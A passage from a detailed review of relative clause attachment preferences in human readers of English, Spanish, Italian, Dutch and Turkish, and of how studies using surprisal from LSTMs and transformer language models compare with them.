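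Their Italian results were striking. Grillo, Fernandes and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo Relatives vs. Relative Clauses*, give the figures: 78.6% high answers when the main verb allowed a pseudo-relative and 24.2% when it did not. The obvious worry is that seeing someone differs from living with someone in other ways, which might affect attachment by themselves. Grillo and colleagues therefore gave thirty English speakers similar sentences:

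| Sentence | High answers |
|---|---|
| John heard the teacher of the boy that was singing | 37.2% |
| John runs with the teacher of the boy that was singing | 19.5% |
| John heard the teacher of the boy singing | 55.5% |
| John runs with the teacher of the boy singing | 21.1% |

Without "that was", the English sentences can have a structure that reports a perceived event, and high-attachment answers after "heard" rose to more than half. Adding "that was" rules out this structure, yet the verb still made a difference of about 18 percentage points, compared with about 54 in Italian. The materials differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that verb meaning accounts for some of the Italian effect and pseudo-relatives for much of the rest.

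Spanish is a harder case for the theory. *The actress was not on the balcony* (2025) reports two self-paced reading experiments using 40 sets of sentences, whose main verb was either perceptual ("Carmen saw ...") or not ("Carmen called ..."). Earlier ratings had confirmed that Spanish speakers accept pseudo-relatives after the perception verbs. In the first experiment, number agreement forced either high or low attachment. The 153 people analyzed answered 86% of questions correctly after high-attachment sentences and 61% after low-attachment ones. They also read the verb faster under high attachment, but only by 6 milliseconds. In the second experiment, 78 people read fully ambiguous versions and chose high attachment more often than chance. The type of main verb did not change the preference in either experiment.

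The paper also criticises the earlier evidence because the theory predicts almost exclusively high attachment wherever a pseudo-relative is possible, but one Italian questionnaire by Grillo and Costa found only 56.6% high attachment. This criticism seems too strict, since their claim was always about what happens when other things are equal. The persistence of high attachment after "called" is much stronger evidence against the theory.

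Italian also provides contrary evidence. Cairncross, Vogelzang and Tsimpli, in *The pseudorelative not-so-first hypothesis?*, tested pseudo-relatives in other positions. One experiment used sentences like "The son of the doctor that was running the marathon inspired Gianni", where Italian allows a pseudo-relative as the subject. The 38 participants gave about 10% high answers. In another experiment, 40 people matched a standalone phrase to one of two pictures, and about 9% of their choices were high. Cairncross and colleagues accept that the effect of perception verbs in Italian is real and replicable, but these results contradict the general rule that readers choose a pseudo-relative whenever one is available.

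### One language with two labels

Researchers have not settled on any of these explanations, and the preferences vary more than "English is low, Spanish is high" suggests. Hemforth and colleagues varied the position of the two nouns and the length of the clause. High attachment was more common when the nouns were the object of the sentence ("The doctor met the son of the colonel who died") than when they were its subject or topic, and this effect was larger in German and Spanish than in English. Low answers outnumbered high ones in every condition except when the nouns were the object in German, so by this measure Spanish is a low-attachment language.

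| Study | Method | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuetos and Mitchell | questionnaire | low | high |
| Carreiras and Clifton, 1993 | reading times | no difference | high |
| Carreiras and Clifton, 1999 | eye tracking | low | high |
| Fernández | speeded self-paced reading | low | low |
| Fernández | questionnaire without time limit | less high than Spanish | high |
| Hemforth and colleagues | questionnaire | low | low |
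| *The actress was not on the balcony* | self-paced reading with questions | not tested | high |

The disagreement also appears in research on language models. Lee and colleagues list Spanish as a high-attachment language in a table based on Grillo and Costa's survey, but they describe Spanish speakers as preferring low attachment when discussing their own results, which use the items from Hemforth and colleagues. Both labels have a source, but a Spanish model that usually picks the nearer noun is human-like only under the low-attachment label.

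The choice of nouns also affects attachment preferences. Gibson and colleagues cite a 1995 questionnaire study by Gilboy and others in which changing the nouns and prepositions shifted preferences in similar ways in English and Spanish, although Spanish readers still chose high attachment more often overall. *Plausibility as Commonsense Reasoning* (Karakaş, 2026) reports that earlier researchers found no stable preference in Turkish when they carefully balanced the meanings of the nouns. Some of the preference attributed to a language may therefore come from the test sentences.

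Attachment preferences also vary from person to person. Kamerath and De Santo list working memory among the influences on attachment, and *Attachment Preference in Auditory German Sentences* (Harding, Sammler and Kotz, 2019) investigates differences among speakers of a single language. In Fernández's questionnaire, Spanish-dominant bilinguals chose high attachment more often than English-dominant bilinguals did, whichever language they were reading. Spanish speakers recruited in Madrid may therefore have different preferences from those recruited in Boston.

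### Readers who may not choose

All the methods so far assume that a reader settles on one noun. Three eye-tracking experiments by Traxler, Pickering and Clifton (1998), in *Adjunct attachment is not a form of lexical ambiguity resolution*, gave a reason to doubt this. Swets, Desmet and colleagues (2008), in *Underspecification of syntactic ambiguities*, recount that people in these experiments read ambiguous sentences like "the maid of the princess who scratched herself" faster than versions in which only one of the two people could have done the scratching.

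This "ambiguity advantage" is hard to explain with late closure. If readers always began with low attachment, an ambiguous sentence should take as long as one that turns out low, since neither requires revision. One alternative is a race, in which readers start building both structures and adopt whichever they finish first. Suppose that they finish the low structure first 60% of the time and that revising a wrong choice takes 100 milliseconds. Revision then adds an average of 40 milliseconds to sentences that force low attachment, because readers adopted the high structure in 40% of cases, and 60 milliseconds to sentences that force high attachment. It adds nothing to ambiguous sentences, because either structure is acceptable.

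Another explanation, from Swets and colleagues, is that readers of an ambiguous sentence may not attach the clause to either noun. They used self-paced reading and varied the questions that followed. Readers tended to choose an attachment when the questions required them to resolve the ambiguity, but tended to save time by leaving it unresolved when the questions concerned only superficial features of the sentence. If this is right, a forced-choice question can create the preference it is supposed to measure.

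The matter is not settled. Logačev, in a dissertation on the two models, argues that the evidence from Swets and colleagues is inconclusive and presents a Turkish reading experiment that counts against the idea that readers strategically leave attachments open. Even on the race account, though, the winning attachment varies, so the same reader may understand the same sentence differently at different times.

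### What a fair human baseline needs

The people and the model should get the same sentences. Clause length, sentence position, the main verb and the choice of nouns all shift human answers, so the percentage of people who choose a reading in one set of sentences is a poor standard for another set. The sentences also need checking for plausibility. Before running the Spanish experiments with Carmen, the researchers asked 120 people to rate simple sentences such as "The grandson was smoking in front of the hospital" and "The shopkeeper was smoking in front of the hospital", and kept only pairs that sounded equally natural.

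The tasks should also match. A chat model's answer to "Who was divorced?" should be compared with human answers to that question, and surprisal at a verb with reading times at that verb. Neither match is perfect. In the Spanish experiment with forced attachment, 39% of answers after low-attachment sentences were wrong even though the verb agreed with only one noun. People evidently do not always use agreement to settle the attachment, so a model that remains somewhat undecided may be behaving as people do.

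Finally, the baseline should include the spread of answers. Grillo and colleagues put low attachment in previous English studies at about 60%. A model that always picks the lower noun agrees with that majority but never gives the answer that people give about 40% of the time. The 60% could arise because everyone wavers, or because three in five people always choose low and the rest always choose high. Individual scores help to distinguish these cases if there are enough items. With 24 items, someone who has a 60% chance of choosing low on each would usually give between 10 and 19 low answers, so only scores well outside that range are good evidence that people have different preferences.

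## Experiments that measure attachment preferences by surprisal

Davis and van Schijndel established the method for this kind of test. They trained LSTMs on Wikipedia, then measured surprisal at a verb that agreed with only one of the two nouns. Later surprisal work on attachment builds on theirs, so their study's weaknesses still matter even though the networks are long out of date.

### Ten networks and 249,600 sentences

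Davis and van Schijndel used five networks for English and five for Spanish. One English network was the best English LSTM from the study by Gulordava and colleagues, and the other four had the same architecture but different random starting weights. The Spanish networks used the architecture that had worked best for Italian. Each network was trained on about 80 million words and had a vocabulary of 50,000.

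Training several copies reduces the risk of mistaking an effect of one network's starting weights for a general preference. But all the copies for a language learned from the same Wikipedia articles, so they could still share a preference particular to that text. Arehalli and Linzen (2024) found that the training corpus significantly changes the pattern of agreement errors an LSTM makes, so networks trained on novels or conversation might have behaved differently.

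The first test used Fernández's 24 items in each language. The second, much larger one started from 40 sentences, taken from Fernández and from the 1993 experiments by Carreiras and Clifton. Davis and van Schijndel picked 40 frequent nouns and put every ordered pair of different nouns into every sentence frame, which makes 40 × 39 = 1,560 pairs. Each pair appeared in four versions:

- Everybody ignored the system of the buildings that was (high)
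- Everybody ignored the systems of the building that was (low)
- Everybody ignored the systems of the building that were (high)
- Everybody ignored the system of the buildings that were (low)

The total is 40 × 1,560 × 4 = 249,600 sentences. They stop at the verb because later words can't affect a left-to-right network's surprisal there.

The attachment score is surprisal at the verb when it forces high attachment minus surprisal at the same verb when it forces low attachment. A positive score indicates a preference for low attachment.

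Testing both "was" and "were" guards against a bias towards plural nouns. In human agreement errors, plural nouns attract the verb more strongly than singular ones, and Arehalli and Linzen report that LSTMs reproduce this asymmetry. Suppose a network favours low attachment by 3 to 1, but making a noun plural doubles the odds of attachment to it. The odds of low attachment are then 6 to 1 after "the system of the buildings" and 3 to 2 after "the systems of the building". The score is 2.07 bits for "was" and 1.10 bits for "were". The average is 1.58 bits, the base-2 logarithm of 3, so the plural bias cancels out.

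### How large the preferences are

The English networks preferred low attachment on both sets of sentences. The Spanish networks had no clear preference on Fernández's items and a slight preference for low attachment on the extended set.

Converting the scores back into weights on the two readings shows how strong these preferences are. Suppose the verb is equally likely under either reading when it agrees with the chosen noun, and impossible when it doesn't. Then the score is the logarithm of the ratio between the weights. With natural logarithms, a score of 0.77 means a ratio of about 2.16 to 1, or 68% low attachment.

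The base of the logarithm is uncertain, so the table shows both conversions. Davis and van Schijndel's formula for surprisal doesn't specify a base, and neither does the description of their released results. The documentation of *neural complexity*, a toolkit for computing surprisal that lists their networks among those it can run, doesn't specify one either.

| Test | Mean score | Low share, natural logarithm | Low share, base 2 |
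|---|---|---|---|
| English, Fernández's items | +0.66 | 66% | 61% |
| English, extended set | +0.77 | 68% | 63% |
| Spanish, Fernández's items | not clearly different from 0 | about 50% | about 50% |
| Spanish, extended set | +0.211 | 55% | 54% |

The base matters little. With either one, the English networks come close to the roughly 60% of low-attachment answers that Grillo and colleagues report for English readers. The match may be partly luck, since the shares come from averages over very different sentences.

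The Spanish share of 54% or 55% is barely a preference. On the sentences that Fernández's participants read, the Bayes factor was below 1/3, so the scores were more than three times as likely if the networks had no preference as if they had one. The paper's title says that recurrent networks "always learn English-like" attachment. A safer conclusion is that the Spanish networks did not learn the preference for high attachment usually attributed to Spanish readers.

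These shares would be too low if the networks were poor at agreement. If a verb were only twice as likely after a noun it agrees with as after one it doesn't agree with, the Spanish score of +0.211 would correspond to 66% low attachment with natural logarithms, or 61% with base 2. Davis and van Schijndel do not report a separate agreement test for the Spanish networks, so the networks' preference could be stronger than it looks.

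### Recency or a learned preference

The English result has two obvious explanations. The networks may have learned that English relative clauses tend to attach low, or they may simply match the verb to the latest noun. Davis and van Schijndel tried to separate these explanations by making the second noun unavailable:

- Everybody ignored the boy that the girls hated that was boring.
- Everybody ignored the boys that the girl hated that was boring.

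"Girl" and "girls" are each the subject of a separate relative clause, so "that was boring" can only describe the boy or boys, and only the first sentence is grammatical. A network that had learned which nouns a relative clause can describe should assign "was" a much lower surprisal in the first sentence than in the second, giving a clearly negative score.

The mean score was +1.15. The networks assigned more probability to the verb when it agreed with a noun that the clause couldn't describe, and the effect was larger than when the clause could describe either noun.

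This looks like a recency bias, but Davis and van Schijndel noted that the networks might instead have learned a real preference for low attachment from English and applied it even where the grammar rules it out. If so, networks trained on Spanish should learn a preference for high attachment, which a separate experiment with an artificial language had shown LSTMs could learn. The Spanish networks did not learn it. Davis and van Schijndel took this as a sign that the networks have a default recency bias and that ordinary text does not teach the human preference.

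The Spanish comparison is weaker than it seems because it assumes that Spanish text favors high attachment. Davis and van Schijndel counted more low than high attachments in the Spanish training text, so a network that reproduced the text's frequencies would also prefer low attachment, even without a recency bias. The comparison also assumes that Spanish readers prefer high attachment, but Fernández found a preference for low attachment in speeded reading.

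Recency alone also doesn't easily explain why the two languages differ so much. A network that always matches the verb to the nearest noun should get similar scores in English and Spanish, yet the Spanish score on the extended set is little more than a quarter of the English one. The scores don't show whether the Spanish networks learned something that favours the first noun, which recency then cancelled out, or were just worse at agreement.

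### The blocked noun is a grammaticality test

Since one sentence in each blocked pair is ungrammatical, these are minimal pairs like those in BLiMP. The English results count against Davis and van Schijndel's conclusion that sentences with a single interpretation overestimate how much syntax a model has learned, because the networks looked human-like on the ambiguous construction and the grammaticality contrast showed that they were not. The Spanish results support using ambiguous sentences only if the usual view of Spanish readers is right.

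The human baseline for the blocked sentences is also indirect. Davis and van Schijndel estimated it from a 2018 study by Tal Linzen and Brian Leonard instead of testing people on these sentences. That study measured how often people make subject-verb agreement errors when a relative clause or prepositional phrase separates the subject from its verb. Davis and van Schijndel acknowledge in a footnote that this is an approximation, because the verb in the blocked sentences belongs to a relative clause describing the object. English speakers with time to think would surely reject "the boys that the girl hated that was boring". It is less clear how often they would miss the error under time pressure, since two relative clauses in a row are hard to read.

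Two relative clauses in a row are probably rare in Wikipedia as well, which makes the networks' failure harder to interpret. The original items have an "of" phrase between the first noun and the verb, while the blocked ones have a whole relative clause with its own subject. *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing* (2026), a study of verbs that wrongly agree with a nearby noun, tests prepositional phrases and relative clauses of this kind in separate experiments. This separation makes sense because Marvin and Linzen's LSTM did well on simple agreement but no better than chance across a relative clause with its own subject. A network might therefore represent the structure of "the nephew of the teachers" correctly but not that of "the boy that the girls hated". The +1.15 would then reflect a weakness with relative clauses and would not show that recency produced the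 original +0.77.

A better control would keep the "of" phrase and rule out attachment to the second noun in some other way. For example, "who" can't normally describe a house, so "the owner of the houses who was" is grammatical and "the owners of the house who was" is not. A network that still favoured the second version would be matching the verb to the nearest noun, in almost the same structure as the original items.

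### What number matching can imitate

The attachment score only measures which noun's number influences the verb, so recency alone can produce the same score as a real attachment preference. Adding more sentences of the same kind would not distinguish a recency effect from an attachment preference.

Weak agreement is an easier problem to solve, because a fully ambiguous version of each sentence makes it measurable. Huang, Arehalli and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale benchmark yields no evidence that language model surprisal explains syntactic disambiguation*, used 24 sets of items that include one:

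- Janet charmed the executives of the assistant who decides almost everything (low)
- Janet charmed the executive of the assistants who decides almost everything (high)
- Janet charmed the executive of the assistant who decides almost everything (either)

The ambiguous version can't reveal a model's preference by itself. But if agreement is perfect and making a noun plural doesn't change the weight the model gives each attachment, the probability of "decides" in that version should equal the sum of its probabilities in the other two. If the sum is larger, the excess shows how often the model allows a verb that disagrees in number with its noun.

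Suppose a model gives low attachment a weight of 70%, and "decides" has a probability of 0.2 after a singular noun and 0.1 after a plural one. The verb's probability is then 0.17 in the low version, 0.13 in the high version and 0.20 in the ambiguous one. Comparing the first two figures directly implies only 57% low attachment, because both include the 0.10 probability of the verb after a plural noun. Adding the two figures and subtracting the ambiguous version's 0.20 gives this 0.10. Removing it from each figure leaves 0.07 and 0.03, which gives the correct weight of 70%.

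Huang and colleagues designed their materials to test whether surprisal from an LSTM and a transformer predicts how much 2,000 readers slow down, including whether it explains the ambiguity advantage. But the same three versions would be a useful addition to any test of attachment preferences.

### Significance and signs

The results on the extended set had p-values below 0.00001 for both languages. With so many sentences, p-values this low are weak evidence of a large effect. The 249,600 sentences form 124,800 pairs. If the pairs were independent and individual scores had a standard deviation of 2, even a mean score of 0.03, which is a split of about 51 to 49, would pass the same threshold.

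The pairs are not independent either, because they reuse the same 40 frames and 40 nouns. If a few frames happen to favour low attachment, filling each with 1,560 noun pairs repeats that chance bias instead of averaging it out. Davis and van Schijndel describe t-tests on the surprisal differences and mention no adjustment for repeated frames or nouns. The English preference seems reliable, since it was also highly significant on Fernández's 24 items, but the Spanish preference appears only in the extended set.

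Many of the generated phrases also make little sense. Davis and van Schijndel defend this by noting that Gulordava and colleagues found models' agreement performance largely intact in nonsense sentences. But attachment depends more on meaning than agreement does. Human preferences change with the choice of nouns, so an average over random noun pairs may not correspond to anything in the human data.

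The charts are also hard to interpret because Davis and van Schijndel counted a pair as low attachment whenever its score was above zero, however small the difference. If the Spanish scores were normally distributed around 0.211, about 58% of pairs would count as low attachment with a standard deviation of 1, and about 98% with a standard deviation of 0.1. The average preference would be the same in both cases.

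The charts compare these percentages with the percentages of human responses, which are a different kind of quantity. If people have a 55% chance of choosing low attachment on every item, about 55% of their answers will be low, whereas a network that puts a weight of 55% on low attachment for every item will have all of its pairs counted as low. The main charts also use different sentences for the two groups, with human results from Fernández's items and network results from the extended set. The significance tests used the original surprisal values, so coding each pair as high or low affects the comparison with people more than the finding that a preference exists.

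### Italian and English transformers

In 2025, Kamerath and De Santo used the method to test whether transformers had an attachment preference in Italian, and whether it changed with the main verb. Italian readers choose high attachment far more often after verbs of perception, which Grillo and Costa attribute to pseudo-relatives.

The study covered five models. GePpeTto is an Italian model based on GPT-2, AlBERTo is an Italian model based on BERT, and multilingual BERT, XLM and XLM-RoBERTa cover many languages. Only GePpeTto is a left-to-right model. The test sentences, 24 sets of four, came from a 2024 reading experiment by So Young Lee and Aniello De Santo. In one set, Maria either "heard" or "worked with" the grandma of the girls, and a relative clause says who was screaming insults. The Italian verb shows which noun the clause describes, since the singular "gridava" matches the grandma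 and the plural "gridavano" matches the girls. *Do LLMs Disambiguate Italian Relative Clause Attachment?*, a two-page version of the study by Kamerath and De Santo, calls this gender agreement, but the two forms differ only in number.

None of the five models showed a significant effect of attachment or verb type, and the main verb did not significantly change the attachment preference in any of them. The figures printed for the combined effect of attachment and verb type in AlBERTo are probably a copying error, because they are identical to those for XLM-RoBERTa and don't fit the rest of AlBERTo's results.

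The English results were more varied. Kamerath and De Santo adapted two sets of materials from Grillo and colleagues and gave them to the three multilingual models. The first experiment used sentences such as "Jim saw the son of the doctors that was having dinner", with either "saw" or "shares the house with" and either "was" or "were". In the second, "the son of the doctors" was part of the subject, as in "The picture of the son of the doctors that was having dinner is old", and "car" replaced "picture" in half the sentences. English readers prefer low attachment in both experiments.

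| Model | After a main verb | Inside the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Multilingual BERT | no significant preference | low, by 2.48 |
| XLM | low, by 1.35 (marginal) | no significant preference |
| XLM-RoBERTa | high, by 2.83 | high, by 2.05 |

The numbers are estimated differences in surprisal. XLM-RoBERTa's differences are larger than any from the LSTMs trained on Wikipedia, and they go against the usual preference of English readers. In the first experiment, multilingual BERT and XLM-RoBERTa also had lower surprisal at the later verb when the main verb was one like "saw", but the drop was about the same for both attachments. The main verb therefore made the later verb easier to predict without clearly changing the attachment preference.

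These differences are a different measure from the attachment score. Davis and van Schijndel compared "was" with "was" after different nouns, whereas Kamerath and De Santo compared "was" with "were" after the same nouns. In every example Kamerath and De Santo print, the first noun is singular and the second plural, so high attachment always goes with a singular verb. A model with a general bias towards "was" would therefore appear to prefer high attachment, and this bias alone could explain XLM-RoBERTa's result. Adding sets with a plural first noun and a singular second noun would distinguish the bias from an attachment preference, because the bias would then favour low attachment.

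Kamerath and De Santo had some reason to expect an effect of the main verb. They based their choice of models on a 2023 study of French by Adèle Hénot-Mortier, who tested whether language models distinguish relative clauses from pseudo-relatives. They describe the French and multilingual transformers in that study as somewhat sensitive to whether a pseudo-relative was possible. However, Hénot-Mortier did not test ambiguous sentences, and a model could learn which verbs allow a pseudo-relative without this affecting which noun it links to the clause.

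### What a null result from 24 sets can show

The Italian estimates are too uncertain to show that the models have no attachment preference, although Kamerath and De Santo say the results can be read that way. For GePpeTto, the estimated attachment difference is 0.17 with a standard error of 0.81, so the 95% interval runs from about −1.4 to +1.8. If both papers use the same logarithm, a preference as strong as the English LSTMs' 0.77 would fit inside that interval in either direction. With this standard error, an experiment would detect a true difference of 0.77 only about 15% of the time. For XLM-RoBERTa, the interval extends more than 6 units either side of the estimate, so we can learn almost nothing about that model from the Italian result.

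The test for an effect of the main verb has the same weakness. In Grillo and Costa's Italian data, high-attachment answers rose from 24.2% to 78.6% when the verb allowed a pseudo-relative, an increase of about 2.4 in the natural logarithm of the odds. The margin of error for the corresponding effect in GePpeTto is about ±2.3, nearly as large as the human effect.

Twenty-four sets can be enough. Davis and van Schijndel found a clear English preference with 24 items, helped by having five networks and always comparing a verb with itself. They also used Bayes factors, which can provide evidence either for or against a difference. The Italian comparison is noisier because each set has its own verb, whose singular and plural forms may differ in frequency or in how they are split into word pieces. Kamerath and De Santo stress how much their results varied from item to item.

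### Surprisal from masked models

The study's other difficulty is that four of its five models are masked models, which have no built-in probability for a word given only the words before it. For this reason, *Quantifying the cross-linguistic effects of syncretism on agreement attraction* (2026) takes surprisal only from left-to-right models and uses BERT-style models to measure attention from the verb to each noun.

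A tester can still score the verb with a masked model in several ways. One is to blank out the verb and leave the rest of the sentence visible, but the model then uses words that come after the verb, like "having dinner", so the result isn't surprisal in the usual sense. Another is to cut the sentence off after the blank, as Buxó-Lugo and colleagues did with RoBERTa. Kamerath and De Santo report using minicons, a software library for scoring text with language models, but don't say which procedure they chose.

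The surprisal values are high enough to suggest an error. In the first English experiment, the baseline surprisal at "was" or "were" is about 20 for multilingual BERT. Even if the unit is bits, that means a probability of about one in a million for one of the most common English verbs, in a position where it fits. For XLM-RoBERTa in Italian, the baseline is 46. Values like these could arise if the software treated a masked model as a left-to-right one and used it for predictions it was never trained to make.

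GePpeTto's baseline of 2.5 is more believable, but it looks rather low. It corresponds to a probability of 8% with the natural logarithm or 18% with base 2, and both are high for a verb like "was screaming". The figure would make sense if the software split the verb into pieces and reported only the last piece's surprisal, but Kamerath and De Santo don't say how they treated split words. *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing* avoids this problem by adding up the surprisals of all the pieces.

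All the English results come from masked models, so XLM-RoBERTa's preference for high attachment is weak evidence about how the model handles relative clauses. The Italian results include one model for which surprisal has its ordinary meaning, but the estimate for that model is too uncertain to show much.

### Larger left-to-right models

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have applied the attachment score to a large left-to-right model. The closest research has different aims. In *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty*, Timkey, Huang and colleagues (2026) computed 409 kinds of surprisal estimate from many models to predict eye movements. Their materials include attachment ambiguities, but the main analysis concentrates on other constructions.

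Karakaş measured attachment preferences in a larger model, Qwen3-30B. The test follows each ambiguous Turkish sentence with two short continuations, one for each reading, and compares their average log probability per word piece instead of measuring surprisal at a verb. Qwen3 favoured high attachment in 16 of 20 sentences, while a small Turkish GPT-2 favoured it in 12 of 40.

The Qwen3 result doesn't fit a simple preference for the noun nearest the relative clause, which in Turkish is the low noun. But recency could favour high attachment in this test, because the continuation comes after the whole sentence, when the high noun is the more recent of the two. In English, recency favours low attachment at the verb. The wording of the continuations may also matter. Karakaş suggests measuring surprisal region by region in future work, which would make the Turkish results easier to compare with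 reading times.

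## Training on artificial languages and counting attachments in real text

If a network trained on Spanish doesn't prefer high attachment, it may be unable to learn the preference, or its training text may not show it. Surprisal scores alone don't reveal which explanation is right. To investigate, researchers can control the training text, which is easiest with an invented language, and count attachments in real text. Davis and van Schijndel (2020) did both.

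### An artificial language

Davis and van Schijndel first checked whether an LSTM could learn high attachment at all. They wrote a small grammar using English words: 30 nouns, each with a singular and a plural form, 14 verbs, four prepositions, the auxiliaries "was/were" and "has/had", and "the". The grammar produces two kinds of sentence:

- Filler sentences have a subject and a verb, with an optional auxiliary, object and prepositional phrases. An example is "The nephew near the children was seen by the players next to the lawyer."
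- Relative clause sentences all have the same shape, as in "The gymnast has met the hostage of the women that was eating", where the attachment is high.

Each training set had 120,000 different sentences. The researchers used the grammar to set how many contained a relative clause and how many of those clauses attached high. They trained five networks on each training set, with the same settings as their English networks. They then tested every network on 300 sentences by measuring surprisal at "was" or "were" after "that".

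Davis and van Schijndel first used training text in which every relative clause attached high, and they increased the number of these clauses ten at a time. Twenty sentences with such clauses out of 120,000, or one in 6,000, were enough to produce a clear preference for high attachment. The mean score was −2.24, which corresponds to a weight of 83% or 90% on the high reading, depending on the base of the logarithm.

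Real text contains both attachments, so a further experiment mixed them. Sentences with relative clauses now made up 10% of the training sentences, or 12,000, and the share of those clauses that attached high varied in steps of ten percentage points. The networks preferred high attachment in all the test sentences when that share was 50% or more, and low attachment in all of them when it was 40% or less.

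At 50%, the relative clauses in the training text favour neither noun, so a network with a recency bias should have preferred low attachment, but the networks preferred high. The filler sentences may explain why. In "The nephew near the children was seen", the auxiliary agrees with "nephew", not the nearer "children", so sentences like this train a network to skip the noun after a preposition. If so, the threshold between 40% and 50% depends on this grammar and could differ in another language.

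The artificial language is also much easier to predict than Spanish. Networks trained on it had a perplexity of 4.6, which means they were roughly as uncertain as if they were choosing among four or five equally likely words each time. Networks trained on Spanish Wikipedia had a perplexity of 40.8. The experiment therefore shows that LSTMs can learn high attachment, but its threshold is only a rough guide to what they would learn from Wikipedia.

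### Counts in Spanish text

After testing the Spanish networks, Davis and van Schijndel counted relative clauses with unambiguous attachment in two collections of Spanish text. Low attachment was 69% more frequent than high attachment in the Wikipedia text they had used for training, and 21% more frequent in newswire text. High attachment therefore accounted for about 37% of these clauses in Wikipedia and about 45% in the newswire.

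The share of high attachments in Wikipedia is below 40%, a level at which the artificial-language networks still preferred low attachment. A network trained on Wikipedia could therefore prefer low attachment just by matching its training text, without any recency bias. The share in newswire falls between the two tested values, so the artificial-language results don't predict which attachment a network trained on news would prefer.

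The size of the preference also fits this explanation. A network that matched Wikipedia exactly would put 63% of the weight on low attachment and score about +0.52 with natural logarithms, or +0.76 with base 2. The actual scores were lower, at +0.211 on the extended set and close to zero on Fernández's items, whereas a recency bias added to the bias in the text should have made them higher. Weak agreement could have shrunk the scores, but the earlier estimate that allows for this, 61% to 66% low attachment, is close to the share in the text.

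The networks may still have had a recency bias, since matching attachment frequencies doesn't obviously explain the English results with the blocked noun.

### Which clauses to count

Other counts of Spanish text differ. Gibson and Schütze cite a small 1996 study by Cuetos and colleagues, who found that 60% of such clauses attached high in their Spanish sample and 38% in their English one. A network that matched that Spanish sample would prefer high attachment. Either the kind of text or the method of counting evidently affects the result, so Wikipedia and one newswire collection are not enough to show that Spanish text in general favours low attachment.

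The result can also depend on which clauses are counted, which Desmet and Gibson (2003) call the "grain size" problem. One could count every relative clause that follows two nouns, or only those whose nouns resemble the nouns in the experiment, and the more common attachment may differ between the two counts.

That happened in Dutch, where readers preferred high attachment in experiments although low attachment was about twice as common in newspapers and magazines. Desmet, De Baecke and colleagues, in *Relative Clause Attachment in Dutch*, collected 1,065 examples from edited articles, online discussion groups and chat channels in Belgium and the Netherlands. Low attachment was more common in all of these sources. But when the first noun was animate, as in "the servant of the actress", most clauses attached high:

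| Text | Share of high attachment |
|---|---|
| Spanish Wikipedia | 37% |
| Spanish newswire | 45% |
| Spanish, 1996 sample | 60% |
| English, 1996 sample | 38% |
| Dutch, all examples | 27% |
| Dutch, inanimate first noun | 18% |
| Dutch, animate first noun | 67% |
| Dutch, both nouns concrete and animate | 66% |

The last row has only 29 examples, less than 3% of the total. Yet nearly all reading experiments had used nouns of this kind, because experimenters can easily show which of two people a clause describes, for instance with "his" or "her". The overall count consisted mostly of phrases like "the abstract of the article", which the experiments had hardly tested. Desmet and colleagues then found in an eye-tracking experiment that reading preferences corresponded to the frequencies once they accounted for the type of noun.

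Later work also called into question the conflict that Gibson and Schütze found between reading and frequency. Their sentences with joined noun phrases used the pronoun "one", as in "and one with a dog", which is rare in text. When Desmet and Gibson used full noun phrases instead, people found the more frequent structure easier. Both cases weaken the evidence against frequency-based theories of reading, but they don't show that readers keep track of frequencies.

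For the Spanish networks, 37% may therefore be the wrong figure to compare with Fernández's items. Those items include people as well as objects such as lids and pens. The extended set instead used frequent nouns from the training text, which presumably refer to people less often because the text is an encyclopedia. If animacy affects attachment in Spanish as it does in Dutch, a network that closely matched its training text should prefer low attachment more on the extended set, and the Spanish networks did. This could be a coincidence, and counting the Wikipedia clauses separately by type of noun would help test whether it is.

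### What writers choose and what readers understand

Davis and van Schijndel went further and suggested, based on their counts, that text may lack something a model needs to interpret sentences as people do. Language models learn from what people write, but the tests compare them with how people read, and different biases may guide writing and reading. In its strongest form, their hypothesis is that no amount of raw text would be enough.

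They based this on research by Andrew Kehler and Hannah Rohde about pronouns, not relative clause attachment. In *Pronominal Reference and Pragmatic Enrichment* (Kehler and Rohde, 2015), 40 people continued short passages such as "The boss fired the employee who was hired in 2002." In half of the passages, the relative clause gave a reason for the event, as in "The boss fired the employee who was embezzling money." Some continuations began with "He", which could refer to either person, and the others could begin in any way.

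When the clause gave no reason, people often went on to supply one, and they mentioned the employee next more often. The clause had no comparable effect on whom they referred to with a pronoun. In free continuations, they used pronouns far more for the boss, who is the subject, whichever clause they had read. But the clause changed how people understood "He". They took it to mean the employee 41% of the time when the clause gave no reason and 21.5% when it did. Readers therefore used information that writers seemed to ignore when deciding whether to use a pronoun.

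Kehler and Rohde explain the difference with Bayes' rule:

P(person | pronoun) ∝ P(pronoun | person) × P(person)

The left side is the reader's interpretation. The right side is the product of the probability that a writer would use a pronoun for a given person and the probability that the writer would mention that person at all. In the passages without a reason, free continuations mentioned the employee next with probability 0.542 and the boss with probability 0.458. The pronoun rates, scaled to add up to 1, were 0.334 for the employee and 0.666 for the boss. The products are 0.181 and 0.305, so the predicted probability that "He" means the employee is 0.181/0.486, or 37%, compared with an actual figure of 41%. For the embezzling passages, the predicted figure is 22.9% and the actual figure was 21.5%.

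This success counts against the claim that text can't teach interpretation. Both numbers on the right side came from free continuations, so Kehler and Rohde used what people wrote to predict how people would read. *Prominence and coherence in a Bayesian theory of pronoun interpretation* (Kehler and Rohde, 2019) distinguishes a weak form of the theory, in which Bayes' rule holds, from a strong form, in which meaning affects whom a writer mentions but not whether the writer uses a pronoun. Even in the strong form, text shows the influence of meaning, because it shows whom writers mention. A learner would still have to work out whom each pronoun refers to, which is difficult but often possible from gender or later sentences.

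More direct evidence on relative clauses suggests that writing and reading agree. In *The correspondence between sentence production and corpus frequencies in modifier attachment*, Brysbaert, Desmet and De Baecke (2002) asked Dutch speakers to complete sentences like "Someone shot the servant of the actress who ...". People tended to attach the clause high when the first noun was animate and low when it was inanimate, as in the Dutch text counts. Readers of Dutch had also preferred high attachment for phrases like "the servant of the actress". Spanish may be different, but a low total in Wikipedia doesn't establish this.

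In a later dissertation, Davis argued that data alone are insufficient for other parts of language too. One example is the rule that prevents "her" from meaning Lori in "Lori helped her". People use this rule to narrow the possible meanings as they read, but the models Davis tested did not. However, a failure like this could come from a weakness in the models as easily as from a gap in the training text.

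### Other sources of evidence about interpretation

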